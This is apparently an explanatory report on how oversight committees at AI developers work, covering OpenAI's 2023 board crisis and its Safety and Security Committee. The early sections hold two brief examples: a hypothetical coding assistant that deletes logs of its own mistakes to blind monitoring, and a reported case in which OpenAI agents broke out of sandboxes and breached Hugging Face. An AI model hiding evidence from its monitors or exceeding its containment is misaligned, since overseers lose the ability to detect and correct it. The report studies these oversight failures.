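# How well independent oversight committees monitor AI developers and act on known problems

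## What oversight committees at AI developers are and what they have to do

An oversight committee at an AI developer reviews the developer's safety decisions and is separate from the managers who make them. The decisions concern AI models, the trained programs behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Managers normally decide first whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, what safeguards it needs, and whether it can go on sale. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or his delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). An oversight committee can question the managers' decisions and, at some companies, overturn them.

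Every corporation has a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and oversees management. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than an ordinary board. Stockholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. These arrangements push a board towards the stockholders' financial interests, while members of the public who might suffer from a dangerous model have no vote. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. This legal form lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, but it does not make them answerable to anyone other than stockholders.

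Few developers had gone further by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. On oversight by a board-level risk committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine 10% or less. Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board. These scores measure what companies have put in writing, and practice may be better or worse. In September 2026 six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) promised in a document signed with President Trump to set up independent committees "within or alongside" their boards, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026).

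### Four kinds of body

A board committee is a small group of directors that handles one subject for the full board. The main example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee lacked this authority when OpenAI (2024) first announced it. Its job then was to make recommendations to the board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive.

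A trust that elects directors oversees a company indirectly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees. They hold a special class of stock that lets them appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reports. The trustees do not rule on individual models, and Anthropic does not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. If they thought a model too dangerous to release, their strongest recourse would be to replace directors, who could then instruct or replace the chief executive.

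An outside advisory panel consists of experts whom a company or public body invites to comment on its plans. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, and West Midlands Police in England have both had one. Such a panel usually cannot compel anything, but its members can apply pressure through publicity, including by resigning. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's social networks, is stronger because it can bind the company in individual cases.

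Outside auditors and assessors work under contract. An auditor typically checks whether a company has followed a set of rules, while an assessor tests the models or safeguards directly. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may be given access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, copies of models saved partway through training, and researchers, depending on the assessment. The blogger Zvi reproduces Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to black out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

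The table shows which of the most important powers each body has. Delaying a model means holding it back until the developer meets a condition, while vetoing it means refusing it outright.

| Body | Information | Advice | Publication | Delay or veto | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee (OpenAI) | The chair receives what the company's directors receive | Yes | Proceedings are confidential | Both, over releases | Not by itself; the foundation's full board can remove the company's directors |
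| Electing trust (Anthropic) | Advance notice of certain major actions | Yes, to board and leadership | No stated power | Neither | Yes, of the directors it elects |
| Advisory panel (typical) | What the organisation chooses to share | Yes | Depends on its terms | Neither | No |
| Outside assessor (Apollo at OpenAI) | Access under contract | Yes, through findings | Yes, subject to redaction | Neither | No |

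### The parts of independence

Companies tend to describe a committee as independent without giving further detail. Independence depends on who appoints the members, who pays them, who can remove them, who supplies their information, and what other interests they hold. A committee can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

Suppose a developer has a five-member safety panel. A charity with no ties to the company pays the members, and the company has no control over the money. But the chief executive chose all five members and can end any appointment with a month's notice. The panel gets all its information from a slide deck that the product team prepares each quarter, and two members own shares in the company. The panel is independent only in how its members are paid, but the company could still truthfully call it "independently funded" in a press release.

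Real bodies also combine independence with company influence, though less crudely. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Sitting trustees choose new ones, but Anthropic says they consult the company. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the founders' part in that choice could help preserve the company's mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

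Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The 2025 restructuring partly addresses this problem. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, and a majority of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgement. Under the memorandum, the company's own board decides whether a director has such a relationship.

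According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. The people who want to launch a model may therefore also be the ones who describe its risks. Kolter can also get information through the company's board, because he may attend all its meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive. This helps, but not with anything that managers also keep from the directors. Rules about appointments or pay do not close this information gap, which is the difference between what management knows and what a committee is told or can find out.

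Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose a stricter standard in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue that an overseer needs the power to bind the company, funding that the company cannot take back, and control over its own membership, and that it should publish its decisions. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are recommending something close to their own institution. Overseers of an AI developer also face a problem that a content board mostly avoids, because the evidence about an unreleased model is on the developer's servers, while anyone can read a disputed post.

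### The decisions to oversee

A model goes through four stages, and somebody could decide to stop at any of them. In training, the developer builds the model's abilities using large amounts of data and repeated trial. In testing, staff look for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in the safeguards. Employees then use the model for practical work inside the company, and finally the company releases it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) combines training and testing into one research stage, followed by internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

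Power over release does not by itself cover the first three. A committee that can only block a launch has no say over a model that is still in training or that employees already use to write the company's software, and harm can start at these stages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI concluded that sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where it trains and tests models, were not enough on their own to contain them. It restructured its internal research systems, which launch decisions do not cover.

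Written rules have tended to focus on the later stages. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, but requires them during development only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* permits, but does not require, risk assessment throughout a model's life. OpenAI tightened its practice after the Hugging Face breach and now monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools.

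The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its authority over earlier stages is less clear. According to the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee reviews safety processes for both development and deployment, and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release". Neither that summary nor the California memorandum mentions halting a training run or withdrawing a model from employees. The memorandum does provide for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which a determined committee could read as covering those earlier stages. At Anthropic, it is unclear whether the company must defer to the board even on release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to do so in the company's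 share prospectus.

### A five-step test

Suppose a developer's coding assistant sometimes deletes the log entries that record its own mistakes. A test engineer notices and reports it in her team's bug tracker. It is now a known problem, meaning that someone in the organisation has recognised and recorded it, even if the oversight committee hasn't heard of it. Five questions then show how the committee performs, and it can fail on any of them.

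1. **Did the committee learn of the problem?** The entry stays in the tracker. Nobody escalates it, that is, passes it up to someone with the authority to stop the work, and the committee's next briefing describes monitoring as normal.
2. **Did it understand the problem?** The entry does reach the committee, as "intermittent log truncation" in a long appendix. No member realises that the company's monitoring software reads those same logs, so that the assistant is destroying the evidence against itself.
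3. **Did it have the power to act?** The members see the danger, but so far only the company's own programmers use the assistant, and the committee's charter covers releases.
4. **Did it use that power?** The charter covers internal use as well. The launch is nine days away, managers promise a repair in the next version, and the chair accepts the promise. Deadlines are only one of the reasons why informed committees hold back.
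5. **Did it check that the problem was fixed?** The committee holds up the launch and managers report a repair. Engineers have corrected the version for customers and left the old one running inside the company, and nobody repeats the original test.

The order of these steps matters when judging a real case. If nobody told a committee about a defect, the case is poor evidence of whether its members would have been willing to act. The remedies also differ, since a veto doesn't help a committee that never hears about problems, and better reporting does little for one that can only advise. Proposals for AI ethics boards, which cover details such as voting rules and terms of office, are easier to judge with a particular step in mind.

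### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

A committee's failures tend to become public because the people harmed complain or sue. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and OpenAI's overseers will now see that claim argued in public. A committee's successes are much less visible. If it asks for another month of testing and the developer agrees, customers get the model a month later without learning why.

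In his one public answer on the point, Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*, that the committee can ask for a release to wait until certain safeguards are in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. There are decent reasons for confidentiality, since managers may speak more freely in private and a description of a security flaw can help an attacker. But it also prevents outsiders from distinguishing an active committee from an idle one. The law does not require companies to publish much about how they govern themselves, as Aprill pointed out to Stokel-Walker.

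Even a full list of halted releases would be hard to interpret. A committee that has never stopped a release may be timid, or managers may fix defects early because they expect a refusal. Delays are also ambiguous. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but such a decision could come from the committee, from managers acting on their own, or from managers anticipating the committee's view. Scores like those of Stelling and colleagues are based on documents, which avoids this problem but leaves out conduct. The public record leans towards failures, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how often a committee asked for a fix and got one.

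## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. These events are unusually well documented because of a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath at the trial, which took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

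### The board's power and its sources of information

OpenAI's *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, describes a nonprofit with full control of its profit-making subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors owed their legal duty to the mission of developing safe and broadly beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people in any subject). They had no obligation to put investors' returns first, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive.

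The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. The outsiders were one vote short of a majority, so they could remove Altman only if an insider joined them.

The outsiders also relied on insiders for information. McCauley told the court that directors could not trust the information they received, which called into question the board's main means of overseeing the business, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In a sworn deposition of October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had little contact with Toner or McCauley before the crisis and saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. He said both seemed to have "some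 familiarity" with the company's operations, though he found this hard to judge.

### ChatGPT

Toner learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from screenshots on Twitter. She said so in a 2024 interview, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), and again under oath, as reported in *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026). She added that the lack of notice had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, supported this account, saying that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern"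 about the release and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They said that ChatGPT was a research project and used GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable answer to concerns that the launch was dangerous, but Toner's complaint was that managers had made a major decision without thinking that the board needed to know. On its own, this complaint would be a weak reason to dismiss a chief executive, since nobody claims that Altman lied about the launch and few people at the time expected it to be so successful.

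### Three incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board

The more serious complaints concern the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was to review models before release. It was still new, and Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. News reports often conflate three incidents in which Altman is said to have misreported the safety board's work or kept quiet about it, although they involved different models and, more importantly, different audiences.

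*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Sworn testimony from Toner and McCauley appears to support this account. According to Mint, they said Altman had misled them by describing a new model's safety review as complete when it was not. Mint does not name the model, but the GPT-4 enhancements are the best match because Altman made that false statement to the directors themselves.

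Microsoft offered a version of GPT-4 to users in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, and Altman did not tell the directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, described the release at the trial. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but the precedent troubled her because OpenAI would need people to follow its safety procedures reliably once models became more powerful. Microsoft carried out the release, so Altman's part in it was his failure to tell the directors afterwards. This mattered because they could hardly ask Microsoft to respect the joint review process if they did not know it had skipped a review.

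Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a later version of GPT-4 did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. When lawyers asked her under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

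Sutskever repeated the same story to the directors without checking it, in a memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in 2025, he said he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. He had believed Murati, and realized only in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand. Murati's testimony is therefore good evidence that Altman misinformed her, but it does not show that the model was not reviewed.

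The GPT-4 enhancements matter most for judging the board, because an overseer has to be able to rely on a plain statement that a safety review has taken place. If Toner's account is right, Altman falsely told the directors that a review had taken place, and she found this out only later.

### Money and a seat on the board

Directors also objected to what Altman had not told them about his finances. They were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Zilis was separately worried about Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. OpenAI was considering a deal with Helion, which did not yet have a product.

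Another dispute concerned Toner's place on the board. She had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. McCauley complained that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner removed. If that is true, the chief executive was using false information to get rid of one of his overseers, and the outsiders had good reason to fear for the board's independence. But Sutskever also disliked the paper. He remembered it as praising Anthropic, a competitor, and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

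### How the directors built their case

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He was waiting until most board members were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which eventually happened after several members left. He then took his concerns to Toner and talked with her, McCauley and D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots.

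On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also wrote a second memo, about Brockman. He sent the one about Altman as a disappearing email because he was afraid of a leak. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced the directors' own concerns, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

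The memo went only to the three outside directors. Sutskever believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This fear explains why the directors gave no warning. It had some basis, since Altman ran the company, employed most of the possible witnesses and had close ties to its investors.

But secrecy also made it hard to check the evidence. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon or to most of the other people whose experiences he described. Murati was his only source for a claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm that Altman had once run, and for a claim that Brockman had lost an earlier job at the payments company Stripe. The memo suggested that the directors might talk to certain employees, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had. Asked why he had not approached them himself, he said that it "didn't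 occur to me". In his deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors could have suspended Altman for a few weeks while lawyers interviewed Murati, Kwon and the others. This would have given him time to organise his supporters, but he did that in a weekend. The directors would at least have had verified facts to show the staff.

### The reversal

On November 16 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. In its public announcement the next day, the board said it had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Sutskever had expected OpenAI's employees not to "feel strongly either way".

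OpenAI executives met the directors and told them that the company would collapse without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that allowing the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Legally her answer made some sense, since the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival. It was also hard for employees to hear from someone who would not tell them in detail what had gone wrong. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

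That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who was on a call with Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, was "very unhappy" about the idea but found the other directors much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday night the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. They also issued a firmer statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign what appears to be this statement. In the following days more than 750 employees signed a letter in which they complained about the board's process and threatened to quit and follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary. Murati was the first to sign the letter, and on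 Monday morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that Sutskever had signed too.

The employees' threat to resign was credible because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he would hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. They could leave together and continue much the same work, so the directors risked being left with almost no staff. Without the offer, employees who resigned in protest would have risked their income, and some would probably have waited to see what Shear did.

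Employees also had money at stake. The dismissal came during a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees, and a collapse of the company would have threatened that sale. It is impossible to know how many people signed for this reason, but money does not explain every signature. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She saw Altman's return as the best way to keep the company together. The letter therefore shows that employees wanted OpenAI to survive, but it is weaker evidence that they thought the complaints against Altman were false.

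The directors said almost nothing, which made all of this worse for them. Their best evidence came from Murati, but they could hardly publish her screenshots without exposing her, and she did not come forward herself. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had influenced the decision. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out. Toner said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, and did not see that she had a pivotal part to play in legitimising it.

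Murati's account is quite different. She criticised Altman but wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The two accounts can be reconciled, because someone can make true complaints about her manager without wanting the board to dismiss him. The directors seem to have assumed from her evidence that she would support the decision, and they should have asked her before making her its public face.

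Soon after the crisis, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The lawyer had argued that directors could be in breach of their legal duties if the company fell apart. Toner rejected this because the nonprofit's duty was to its mission. She may well have been right, but no court ruled on the question that week. The directors who still opposed Altman agreed to step down, and he returned with a new board.

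### Altman's answers and the jury's verdict

In May 2026 the former directors defended their decision under oath. Toner described a pattern in Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight" and said no single act had led to the dismissal. McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture of lying". Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, but called her criticism "completely management related". Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence. According to Gold and Delouya in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, he later voted for Altman's return and said he regretted the dismissal.

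Altman conceded little in his testimony. When Musk's lawyer began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive. When the lawyer put the former directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". His answers do not establish whether he misled the directors about the GPT-4 enhancements.

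Most of the witnesses had interests that could have biased their testimony. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works at his company Neuralink. Murati and Sutskever have each founded their own AI company. Sutskever also still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticisms of Altman are more convincing because he had little financial incentive to damage the company.

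Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. Because the verdict rested on the legal time limit, it did not establish whether Altman had been honest with the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. Even a verdict on the merits might have left both questions open, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making business.

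### The WilmerHale review

The board that took over after the dismissal commissioned the only formal inquiry into it. A special committee led by Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns.

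According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI's new leaders have cited this finding against Toner and McCauley, and it matches Murati's description of her complaints. It is also compatible with the former directors' testimony. They said that they could not trust what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, but did not claim that a particular model was about to hurt someone. A board in that position has a safety problem even if every model is harmless, because it would not know if a model were dangerous.

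OpenAI released its own summary of WilmerHale's review but kept the detailed findings private, so outsiders cannot see what the firm concluded about the GPT-4 enhancements, the India release or GPT-4 Turbo. Zilis testified that this concerned her more than anything else about the episode. The firm was also working for a board that had taken office as part of Altman's return. This does not make the findings wrong. Sutskever said that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed from the process to judge the investigation itself.

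### The five-step test

The board did learn of the problems with Altman's management, but late and mostly by chance. Murati had set out complaints about his management in a September 2022 document, which she apparently gave to Altman himself. Sutskever kept his thoughts about removing Altman from the outside directors for about a year, so part of the information gap was within the board itself, since he was also a director. The directors had no dependable way to hear from employees below Altman. A later section discusses how boards can get such information.

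The directors understood that they could not oversee a company whose chief executive they did not trust. They were less sure of the facts because they relied partly on second-hand reports. They also misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react to his dismissal.

On paper, the board had about as much power as an overseer can have, and WilmerHale agreed that the directors were entitled to use it. In practice, though, they needed Murati to run the company, employees to stay and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computing power. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

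The board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, which makes the case unusual. After the ChatGPT launch, the directors had complained and, as far as the testimony shows, done nothing more. A year later they went straight to dismissal. They could have tried a smaller step first, such as requiring the Deployment Safety Board to report to them directly, which would have addressed the false clearance without a fight over who ran the company.

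The board that dismissed Altman could not check whether the problem was fixed, because the directors who wanted him out had lost their seats. Their successors commissioned the WilmerHale review and set up the Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Murati testified that the problems with Altman's management continued after he came back.

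## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Four of its first nine members were directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine worked for OpenAI.

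Fortune (2024) reported that earlier in the month the committee was formed, Sutskever and Jan Leike, another leading safety researcher, had left OpenAI, and Altman had dismantled the team focused on AI safety. Two directors with relevant expertise soon joined the committee. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led US Cyber Command, and Kolter researches the safety and robustness of AI models at Carnegie Mellon University.

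In September 2024, after the review, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, "along with the full board", could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But Altman still sat on the board. The committee would also approve a new company-wide safety framework, receive regular reports on models before and after release, and have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

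### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

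Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the power to require safeguards and halt a release. Their main effect is to stop OpenAI from quietly taking these powers away. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee its "effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

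The exact extent of that right is unclear. The memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but the public doesn't. OpenAI also hasn't published the September 2024 board resolution that first set out the committee's authority.

Another condition is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. For example, if delaying a model by a month would lose the company a large contract, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that lost income against the danger to the public, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the lost income.

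This rule is strict but would be hard to enforce. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could argue that OpenAI needs the contract to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The rule applies to directors and committee members, but managers make most day-to-day safety decisions. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues.

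Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public, checked in early September 2026 whether OpenAI had complied with each commitment. It found the mission-only rule in the company's charter but rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. This inference is weak because a breach can show that safeguards failed without showing whether the directors discussed them or what they considered if they did.

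The company must also supply the foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources that it "reasonably requires" for its mission, including access to models, research and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, so the foundation would prevail in any dispute over resources that its directors were willing to raise.

The two states worded one condition differently. Delaware required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, and Kolter counts as one of them. California required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. When Not For Private Gain checked, Kolter was still the only director serving solely on the nonprofit's board, and two directors appointed in July had joined both boards.

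Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board later in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's condition, and California's too unless "current" there means a director already serving in October 2025. In that case, one of those directors would have had to leave the company's board, but the condition seems meant to give the foundation a second director with no duties to the company, as Christiano's appointment does.

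The company also promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found no report in early September but expected the first one soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. The anniversary has passed and no report seems to have appeared, though OpenAI might say it still has time because the memorandum sets no calendar date. The report is the only one of these commitments that would tell the public directly how the company is doing. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use it to explain when the committee had acted and what staff it had.

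Any dispute about the memorandum goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the foundation as well as the company in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and timely information. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

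### Delays and release decisions

In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed a model. When he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

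The committee's two formal requests for delay, along with the informal delays, are the best available evidence that it does something. When the restructuring went through, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The formal requests are at least some evidence that it has. The informal delays may be more important, because they suggest that managers normally wait for the committee's questions to be answered before they launch.

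But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, when, why or for how long. A request to wait three days for a missing test result and a request to wait three months for better safeguards would both fit his description. Without those details, the lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would hurt the company much. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing the performance of a committee that he chairs.

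GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, should have been a demanding case for the committee. OpenAI had classed the model's cyber capabilities as "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It had intended to add safeguards for that level to the framework before any model reached it, but had not done so when it classed Astra as Critical. Instead, it announced measures specific to Astra, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring, and said it would update the framework.

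Any committee member who reviewed Astra therefore had to judge its safeguards without a written standard. A strong committee might have used this freedom to set a high bar, but a weak one would have found it hard to refuse without being able to point to a rule the company had broken. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's decisions about Astra in some detail but doesn't describe the committee's part in them. The public does not know what the committee asked for, or whether either of Kolter's two formal requests concerned an early version of the model. Kolter testified months before the launch, so those two would not include any later requests.

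It is also unclear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that "we" were holding such models back, and added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the internal Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the committee. The decision would be the clearest known use of the committee's power if the committee made it, but if managers made it and told the committee afterwards, it would be stronger evidence of their own caution than of the committee's oversight.

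The committee may have a role in decisions other than releases. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

### Staff, time and overlapping boards

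The committee's members serve part-time. Kolter heads a university department, for example, and D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer website. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help the members oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to work on grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September.

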